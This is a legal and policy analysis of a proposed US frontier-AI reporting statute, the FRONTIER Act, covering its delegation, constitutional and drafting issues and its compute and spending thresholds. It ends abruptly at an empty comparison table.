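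Biden's cloud provisions relied on the same emergency law as the tariffs, but they had a better legal basis because that law expressly lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers. It covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it could not support a reporting duty on an American company training a model on its own machines. Biden used the Defense Production Act for that duty. A challenger would have argued that AI safety had little to do with defense supply, and BIS could have answered that it had long used section 705 of the Act to survey industries and that filing a notice takes little effort. BIS's open-ended questions about safety would have been harder to defend.

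A new statute that names training runs and clusters removes most of this risk. The danger would return if an official tried to turn a reporting power into control over development, for example by refusing to accept a notice until the company changed its plans. An instruction to "take appropriate measures to monitor advanced AI" would invite both the attempt and the lawsuit. A safer clause would grant the power to add questions and rule out the rest:

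> The Under Secretary may by regulation require a covered developer to include in a notice additional facts about the size, timing, location or security of a covered training run. This section does not authorize the Under Secretary to prohibit, delay or require approval for a training run.

The second sentence withholds a power that a reporting duty does not need. If Congress wants to let officials stop dangerous training, it should do so in a separate section, as the FRONTIER Act does with emergency orders. The Act's registration requirement is drafted less carefully. It bars large developers from working on frontier models unless they register, so a developer could argue that registration is a license to do business.

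### How much guidance Congress must give

Even a clear grant of power can be unconstitutional if Congress gives no guidance on how to use it. The nondelegation doctrine requires an "intelligible principle", meaning instructions that set the agency's goals and the limits on its power. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

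In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate. The ruling, decided six to three on 27 June 2025, reversed a federal appeals court that had held the arrangement unconstitutional. According to HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025), a law firm's summary, Justice Kagan's opinion found that Congress had supplied "determinate standards" for running the program. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*, a critical account, reports that she also rejected the argument that Congress must put a numerical limit on every program that raises money.

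Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the acceptable amount of discretion depends on the size of the power. All three main opinions stressed this link and the need to read each phrase in the context of its statute, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. A duty to report facts is a small burden compared with a tax on phone companies, so it needs less guidance from Congress. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act need more, because they can stop a company's work on a model.

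The FRONTIER Act's weakest delegation for this purpose is probably in the incident reports. Besides the date and the reason for reporting, a company must supply "any additional information required by the Under Secretary by regulation". The bill gives no purpose or limit for these additions. A court would probably uphold the clause by reading it narrowly, as covering only facts about the incident. Kagan took a similar course with the FCC, citing *Loper Bright* as she read the agency's powers narrowly, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. So an agency can win the constitutional argument and still find that it has less power than it had assumed. Congress can prevent that by stating the purpose itself:

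> The Under Secretary may add an item to the contents of an incident report only after finding, in writing, that the item would help the Government identify the cause of incidents, limit their harm or prevent others. In making that finding, the Under Secretary shall consider the cost of reporting and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

Delegating to private organizations raises a related problem. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the Court allowed a private company to help the FCC run its fund because the FCC made all the decisions and used the company only for non-binding advice. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations also mostly give advice, since they recommend corrective actions and the Attorney General decides whether to sue. But each organization also decides how often to report on a company beyond the minimum of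 twice a year. Adding one sentence to the Act would help: "No finding, schedule or recommendation of an independent verification organization binds a developer unless the Under Secretary adopts it."

### The case against broad delegations

Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in the FCC case, and many conservative and libertarian lawyers agree with them that the Court lets Congress delegate far too much. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and an official who can make the same rule alone avoids the votes and the veto that restrain Congress. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that no precedent would prevent the Court from striking down a law for delegating too much.

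A broad clause also carries a practical risk, because its powers are available to whoever holds the office. An Under Secretary with a general power to demand information could use it to harass a company that had offended the president, or to replace useful questions with useless ones. Supporters of AI regulation should take this risk seriously, since they may have no say in who writes the first rules.

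The usual defense of delegation is that Congress cannot pass a new law every time engineers change how they train models. Leaving an outdated statute in place would also be a policy choice, though one that no one had voted for. Six justices accepted delegation in the FCC case, and Congress has relied on it for matters ranging from air pollution limits to drug approvals.

The two sides of the delegation debate are fairly close on a reporting law. Dissenting in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch accepted that Congress may set the policy and let officials "fill up the details", or make a rule depend on facts that officials find. A statute that lists who reports, what they report and when, and lets an agency define a counting method, would have a good chance even under his test. The nondelegation objection is much stronger against a bare power to "oversee advanced AI". A drafter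 who expects the law to outlast the Court's current majority should prefer narrow delegations, and accept that Congress will have to amend the law when one proves too narrow.

### Testing section 3 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 3 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives takes the narrow approach. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on frontier AI frameworks, licenses for verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger a new disclosure. It also permits rules on report formats, redactions, and how state attorneys general opt in, and allows increases in the coverage thresholds. Unlike many regulatory statutes, it grants no general power to make rules "necessary to carry out" the Act.

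This design would hold up well against the challenges described above, because a judge could hardly call any of its delegated powers hidden or vague. The instruction to set criteria for a "substantial modification" is a clear express delegation, since it names a defined term and leaves the details to the agency. The statute also lists nine topics to guide the framework rules.

But Congress's list of permitted rules omits important subjects, including notice of training runs and reports on clusters, so the Under Secretary could not require either. An attempt to add them through the framework rules would probably fail, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a count of operations is not a protocol. Nor could the Under Secretary issue a binding definition of "loss of control", one of the incidents that a company must report. If a company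 decided that a model that had copied itself to an outside server was not out of control, a judge would decide years later whether the company was right.

A general power would fill some of these gaps, but since *Loper Bright* nobody can be sure how much freedom it gives an agency to define terms. It could also let a hostile official weaken the reports. Congress could deal with both problems by making the power explicit and allowing it to work in only one direction:

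> The Under Secretary may prescribe regulations that define any term in section 4 or set the form and method of filing under it. No such regulation may remove or narrow a duty, postpone a deadline in this Act or reduce the contents of a report.

The cross-references also need fixing. Section 3 cites the numbered definitions in section 2 by letter, apparently because an earlier draft used letters, and other references point to the wrong place.

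| Reference in the July text | What is there | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Power to raise the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2" | Nothing | Paragraph (12), frontier model |
| Subsections (k), (o), (p), (t) and (v) of section 2 | Nothing | Paragraphs (11), (15), (16), (20) and (22) |
| Threshold changes must take account of entities "subject to sections 5 and 6" | Independent assessments, and a clause making the duties cumulative | Sections 4 and 5, which contain the reporting and assessment duties |
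| Fines for a very large developer that violates "subsection (k)" of section 5 | The opt-in for state attorneys general, which asks nothing of developers | Subsection (l), on keeping records |

Courts will correct a drafting mistake if the evidence is strong enough. In a 1993 case involving the Independent Insurance Agents of America, the Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 law and held that Congress had not later repealed a banking provision. The lettered references in the FRONTIER Act are a good candidate for the same treatment, because counting through the alphabet gives the right definition every time and the literal reading points to no definition.

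The wrong references to sections 5 and 6 and to subsection (k) are harder for a court to correct, because those provisions exist and a judge can give the words some effect. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the Supreme Court applied an awkward provision of the bankruptcy code as written and left it to Congress to restore words that seemed to have been dropped by accident. Judges are also reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its terms. If the reference to subsection (k) stays, a very large developer that destroyed its assessment records would probably face no fine under section 5, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

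Even a drafting mistake that the government should be able to explain can leave a law in doubt for years. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered insurance subsidies on exchanges "established by the State", and opponents argued that these words excluded people in the many states that used the federal exchange. The Supreme Court sided with the government in *King v. Burwell*, but not until June 2015. A company facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would have a strong reason to bring a similar case, and the power to update the threshold would remain in doubt until the case ended.

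A committee can fix these errors in a few minutes before enactment, but fixing them afterwards takes another act of Congress, in which opponents can demand something in return. The bill can still be changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had released a section-by-section summary of her rewrite ten days earlier, but not the full text.

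### Confidential reports and published ones

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts are fairly tolerant of requirements that a business give customers plain facts about its product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, such a requirement is valid if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement reasonably serves a government interest without an excessive burden. Courts apply much stricter tests when a company must give an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject.

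A confidential report to an agency is easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's First Amendment objection to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it held. The government needs information to function, and tax returns are compelled speech too. A training-run notice that lists dates, locations and the number of operations is the same kind of report.

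Courts can strike down a reporting requirement even when the state promises to keep the reports confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret but had mistakenly put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential too, but the court objected that companies had to form and record opinions about speech.

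The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summary of risks from internal use also requires companies to make judgments, so a company could cite the *NetChoice* ruling to challenge it. The government could reasonably answer that the summary covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't require companies to decide which opinions or articles are harmful.

The published frameworks, audit summaries and deployment reports are more exposed to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report to the state, for publication, how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as disputed. The bill reduces this risk by letting each company describe its own thresholds and methods, so no company has to repeat the government's opinion. But its ban on statements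 that knowingly "convey a false impression" adds risk, because a company could attack that phrase as vague even though the bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

A drafter should ask for test results and avoid general assessments. "Each developer shall publish an evaluation of the dangers its models pose to society" would probably invite strict review. This version would be easier to defend:

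> The developer shall publish the results of each test it has conducted for the capabilities listed in subsection (b), and describe the method. The developer may add any explanation or statement of disagreement. If a court bars enforcement of the duty to publish, the developer shall file the same information confidentially with the Under Secretary.

The last sentence is a fallback, so a company that won its case against publication would still have to inform the government. Courts apply such provisions. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in a budget law and put into effect the substitute procedure that Congress had written in case that happened.

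### Keeping the rest of the law alive

When a court strikes down one part of a statute, it must decide whether Congress would have wanted the rest to stand without it, and it usually keeps the rest. In 2020, the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from the federal ban on automated calls to cell phones and left the ban in place. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down an entire federal law on sports betting because one part was invalid and it concluded that the other provisions made no sense alone.

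The FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, the standard provision for keeping the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it. The section on emergency orders is an obvious target for a constitutional challenge, since it lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a company's work before a hearing, and willful violations carry up to ten years in prison. The reporting duties should remain in force even if a court strikes down that section. Congress should also plan for a court blocking the federal reporting requirements but leaving in place the section that bars states from requiring their own reports.

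> If a court holds any provision of this Act invalid, or bars its application to a person or circumstance, the other provisions and applications remain in effect. While a court order bars enforcement of a reporting duty in this Act, section 9(b) does not apply to state laws that require similar reports.

The FRONTIER Act sets detailed rules for court review only for emergency orders. Those cases must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. A company cannot contest the validity of a final order when the government sues to enforce it. The bill has no similar provisions for rules or reporting duties, so a company challenging either could choose among district courts around the country. Many challengers of federal rules choose Texas, where appeals go to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against the FCC's fund.

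Rules can also be challenged years after they are issued. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the ordinary six-year limit for suing begins only when a rule injures the plaintiff, so a company founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that a district judge in an enforcement case may reject an agency's reading of the law, even if a statute sends challenges to an appeals court, unless Congress has expressly barred the judge from doing so.

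Congress has recently been willing to write stricter provisions. The TikTok law sent every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, with short deadlines, and the Supreme Court upheld it less than nine months after Biden signed it. The energy permitting bill that the House passed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), also limits when and for how long opponents can sue over project approvals. The September text sent many of these cases straight to the courts of appeals and set 150-day limits, as the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) reported. A clause for a reporting law could read:

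> A person may challenge this Act, or a regulation under it, only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and only within 60 days after enactment, after publication of the regulation, or after the person first becomes subject to it. No court may review the validity of a regulation in an enforcement action if the person could have challenged it under this section. A petition does not suspend a reporting duty unless the court so orders.

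The third starting date is for new companies, which could not have sued earlier. The clause must also clearly identify the court. In the tariff litigation, two small businesses won in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the Supreme Court ordered that court to dismiss their case for lack of jurisdiction and ruled on the merits in a parallel case that had started in the Court of International Trade.

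The choice of court also determines which precedents apply. The D.C. Circuit decided *Full Value Advisors*, which favors confidential reports. It also struck down part of a rule that made companies state publicly that their products had "not been found" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa, and the developers' lawyers would cite that decision against a requirement to publish risk reports. The California rulings came from the Ninth Circuit, which would otherwise hear many of the developers' cases because most large AI developers are based in California. But if one court hears every case, a bad decision applies nationwide and no other appeals court can reach a different result. That makes Supreme Court review less likely, because disagreement between appeals courts is the most common reason the Supreme Court takes a case.

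## Setting the threshold and deciding who may change it

A reporting law binds only the companies above its threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can make the law ineffective even if it holds up in court. Industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They have not agreed on where that category begins. Congress has to set the initial threshold and decide who may change it, and in which direction.

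### What 10^26 operations catches

When Biden adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model was known to have reached it. The first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, in the version that runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thought the true figure probably lay between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may have been below the threshold. Epoch AI gave no estimate for eight entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

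Public knowledge has barely improved since. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run, although it estimated that training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An online commentary, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that the largest current models took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. An official setting a threshold today would have to choose between guesses that differ by a factor of 2.6. The training-run notices proposed earlier would replace those guesses with figures from the companies.

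The number of models above the threshold is probably growing fast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute that companies will use for AI. They assumed that 40% would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses, are cumulative totals of released models at the end of each year.

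| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI started from investment in the largest training run and reached a similar forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and 235 by 2030. Because both forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI database, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, but they had built it with data from those years. Both forecasts also miss unannounced models.

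The burden of reporting falls on companies, and there are fewer companies than models. If each company had released three models above the line, 24 models would mean eight companies, which is within the range of zero to 15 that BIS estimated in 2024. At the same ratio, 81 models would mean 27 companies. A small office could handle short notices from 27 companies but would have more trouble overseeing their risk frameworks and audits, so this growth is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties than for a notice of training runs.

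### How well compute predicts danger

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the usual case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and officials can define and measure it fairly easily. Because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

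If a company hasn't published a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is close enough to support the correlation between compute and performance among models built by similar methods.

Newer models get better scores from the same compute, though, so Epoch AI left older ones out of its comparison. It still estimated the training compute of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, at 4.6 times the true figure, probably because DeepSeek's engineers got unusually good results from each operation. Epoch AI did not try the technique on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they may not follow the same relationship between compute and scores.

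Some models improve partly through inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or tries many answers. The paper found no regime with a compute threshold that imposes any duty on inference. It also cites earlier work on how developers can stay under a threshold, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

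Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the small model keeps much of the large one's ability, while its own training may use very little compute. It also reports that companies were already using about four times as much compute for inference as for training, and predicts that inference's share will rise.

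More compute does not guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 had the most pretraining (the first long run on text and other data) of any model at its release, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Regulators could once predict roughly what a larger run would produce. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes that predictability as a benefit of an era that may be ending.

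The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes reinforcement learning but not inference. For a distilled model, it would probably also leave out the compute that went into the larger teacher model. A large developer could therefore release a small, highly capable model without publishing a deployment report, even though it had to publish one for the teacher.

These weaknesses matter less for a duty to report than for a ban or a licensing rule. A threshold that is too low makes a company spend a few hours on a form for a harmless training run, while one that is too high can leave the government without warning of a dangerous run. A drafter who wants only a notice has reason to set the threshold low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals by researchers for international limits on AI, four of which give numbers. Their thresholds for prohibiting a run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.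 Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25, all below the American threshold. The people who write such proposals worry about AI more than most legislators do, but the thousandfold spread in the monitoring thresholds suggests that research alone won't settle the number.

Companies would also count their own operations. None of the regimes in the European Union, the United States or Britain had an independent way to check the figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reports from cluster operators would give American officials at least a partial check.

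### Fixed numbers and numbers that officials can move

If Congress writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into the statute and lets no agency change it, every company can tell from the law whether it is covered. A trade association has no rule to challenge, and an Under Secretary who dislikes the law cannot weaken it by raising the threshold, which is a serious advantage for a statute that has to survive a hostile administration.

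But fixed thresholds become outdated. In the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to report mergers, Congress set one of the reporting thresholds at $15 million. Inflation brought deals of ever smaller real value under the law until 2000, when Congress raised the figure to $50 million and tied later adjustments to the size of the economy. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. A 24-year wait for that change was tolerable for a merger law, but it would be too long for an AI law if the number of models above its threshold more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning expect.

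Biden's order took the opposite approach and told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them current. The best argument for giving an agency this discretion is that nobody in 2023 could have set a threshold suited to reasoning models or distillation. An agency that receives reports would learn sooner than Congress that the threshold was wrong, and it could change it without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

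An agency with full discretion over the threshold could also raise it to 10^40 operations, so high that the law would cover no one. Opponents might have trouble challenging the change in court. Companies freed from reporting would have no reason to sue, and anyone else would have to show that the change injured them. Readers of published deployment reports might be able to, because the Supreme Court has accepted the loss of legally required information as an injury. But confidential notices go only to the government, so no one outside it would lose anything tangible if they stopped.

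Congress can let the agency change the threshold within limits set by statute. The limits would stop an overzealous official from lowering it to cover small companies, or a hostile one from raising it until the law covers almost no one. They would also help defend the delegation if someone challenged it. But the limits can become outdated too. A ceiling of 10^27 operations looks generous in 2026, but if the largest runs keep growing at 4.6 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, most leading models could be far above it by 2029. An official who wanted to keep the law focused on a few leaders could not then raise the threshold far enough.

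### Formulas that pull in opposite directions

An automatic formula would change the threshold without a decision by Congress or the agency, just as the merger law adjusts its thresholds for inflation. There are two obvious formulas for compute.

One approach is to lower the reporting threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps covering the same level of capability. Suppose that at enactment a model needs 10^26 operations to give expert-level help with cyberattacks, and that this requirement falls threefold each year. That rate is an assumption, but it is close to estimates for language models up to 2023. The same capability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

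The other formula would tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at one-tenth of it. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look up the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period and require reports on any new model at least one-tenth as large. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold would grow at the same rate.

| Years after enactment | Fixed line | Line that follows the capability | Line that follows the largest run |
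|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

After two years, the thresholds set by the two formulas would differ by a factor of about 190. The choice between them depends on the law's purpose. If Congress wants to know who has a dangerous capability, it should tie the threshold to that capability and accept that the law will cover more companies every year. If it wants early warning of new capabilities, it should tie the threshold to the largest training run.

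A threshold that follows the largest training run keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, though their intervals run from 6 to 35. The drawback is that a model large enough to require a report in 2027 might not require one in 2029, when dozens of companies could build its equal. The government would have learned about the capability when it first appeared, but it wouldn't know who had it by 2029.

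For a short notice of training runs, early warning is probably the better aim. Once hundreds of companies can reach a capability, a small office reading notices will not contain it, and the government will need other defenses. But if the threshold is tied to the largest run, one company could raise it for all its rivals by training an enormous model. Such a threshold also requires reliable information about the size of the largest run, so Congress would have to require reports before it could use one.

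### Triggers based on money

A law that regulates companies rather than models avoids some of these difficulties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers and not use tests based on particular models or their uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and most American proposals have since included the idea.

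A threshold based on research and development spending would still cover a rich laboratory if its training methods changed, for example if it split a run in two or shifted work from training to inference. Such a laboratory has weights worth stealing, and its engineers may be using unreleased models to build better ones, regardless of which model has crossed 10^26 operations. Its accountants can also tell it whether the law applies, without arguing over what counts as an operation. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that tying coverage to this spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

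Spending is a poor measure of danger, though. A bank or a carmaker can spend a billion dollars on AI without training a dangerous model, and an efficient laboratory can build one for much less. Private companies do not publish their accounts, so outsiders could not tell whether one had failed to report. A spending test alone would also give the government no date on which to expect a notice, because spending builds up gradually while a training run has a start date. For these reasons, most drafters combine spending with compute.

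Proposals combine revenue and spending tests in different ways. An earlier proposal by Anthropic, reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, would have covered companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. That would include a company that spends heavily and sells nothing, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out because it requires companies to meet both tests.

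### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies are covered. Any company above it has the basic duties, whatever its size. The heavier duties depend on revenue and spending tests for large developers ($50 million and $1 billion over 36 months) and very large ones ($5 billion and $10 billion). A company includes its affiliates' figures and checks the totals on the first day of every month. The $1 billion averages about $333 million a year, a third of the yearly spending figure in Anthropic's earlier proposal.

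Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise the compute line and the dollar amounts by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it will best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. In doing so, the Under Secretary must weigh advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of building models, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise afterward, so a company cannot use it to escape a fine for an earlier violation.

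Better algorithms usually reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the factor that Congress lists first will often favor a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it. In the threefold example above, suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations two years after enactment. That is nearly four times what the cyberattack capability then requires, but the company has no obligations under the bill because it is below 10^26. At the two-year review, the Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold should be 10^25 but would have no power to adopt it. The bill would not require a public statement that the threshold was too high, because the review considers only whether to raise it.

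The sponsors had good reasons for letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. A company below the threshold can plan for years without fearing that an official will bring it under the law. Small firms and open-source developers have worried that a rule written for a few laboratories would spread to thousands, and the limit prevents an official from spreading it by lowering the threshold. The limit also makes the bill more acceptable to members who distrust regulators. If the number of covered companies grows as Kumar and Manning expect, an official will need the power to raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable.

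The limit does not wholly prevent coverage from growing, because more companies will cross a fixed threshold. One clause could speed this up by including in the compute total both "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to a preceding model. Under a literal reading, a start-up that downloaded a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and adapted it on a few machines would inherit the whole total, become a frontier developer, and owe deployment and incident reports. European Commission guidelines avoid this result by generally treating a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. Congress could adopt the same fraction, or count only the developer's own operations.

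The dollar tiers weaken the case for allowing only increases in the compute threshold. They already protect small companies from audits, registration fees and published frameworks, wherever the threshold is set. A power to lower it only for companies above the $1 billion tier would place no new duties on start-ups. As the bill stands, the tiers do not apply to companies that stay below the compute threshold, because a company's spending counts only if it is a frontier developer. A laboratory with $6 billion in revenue and $20 billion in development spending over the 36 months would be outside the Act if it kept every run just under 10^26 operations. Training one model above the threshold would make it a very large developer, because it already meets both money tests. Even then, its framework would have to cover only the models above the threshold, and it would not have to report a theft of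 its smaller models' weights.

The revenue and spending tests also have gaps. A laboratory that raised $4 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would miss the revenue test and owe only the basic duties, unless interest on its bank deposits took it past $50 million. The bill does not define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether that interest would count. Development spending includes training, evaluation and security but not the cost of serving customers. A company that used the same chips for development and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two, and the method it chose could determine its tier.

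The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is under such control, whereas most statutes say "directly or indirectly". A parent company that owned its AI laboratory directly could therefore argue that the two were not affiliates and that only the laboratory's own revenue counted. A court might well reject the argument, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove it.

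The two-year review is slow for this technology. If the first review came after two years, the rulemaking took another year and the 180-day delay followed, the first change would take effect three and a half years after enactment. If the largest runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would be about 200 times larger by then. That growth rate may not last, and the Under Secretary may act before a review is due, but the bill does not require early action.

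### Europe, California and Anthropic

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on what the model can do and how many people use it. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

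Giving officials the power to change a threshold does not ensure that they will use it on time, as the EU's experience suggests. So far the pressure there has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, though, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold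 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The European experience also gives some reason to doubt that an agency with the power to raise or lower the threshold would gradually cover more companies. Governments that lobbied the Commission wanted fewer companies covered. An American agency with the same power would hear mostly from companies that wanted the threshold raised, so it would probably lower it only after an incident that embarrassed the agency.

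Congress could not copy the whole European system, in which either the European Parliament or the member governments can block the Commission's amendment by objecting to it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An American statute therefore has to set limits on changes to the threshold in advance.

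California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and adds heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law doesn't let any official change either number. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which the legislature need not adopt. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, contrasts this with the European Commission's power to amend the EU's threshold. It wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, to develop a definition based on capabilities.

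Legislators care about capability, and a threshold based on it would catch the distilled models and efficient newcomers that a compute threshold misses. But a company cannot test a model before training it, so a capability threshold cannot trigger a notice before training. It also depends on tests that a developer can run badly or not at all. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts that California legislators put a compute threshold into an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Congress could address his objection by using a capability threshold for reports at release and keeping a compute threshold for notices before training.

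Anthropic (2026) takes roughly that view in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

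| | Compute line | Company test | Who can change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
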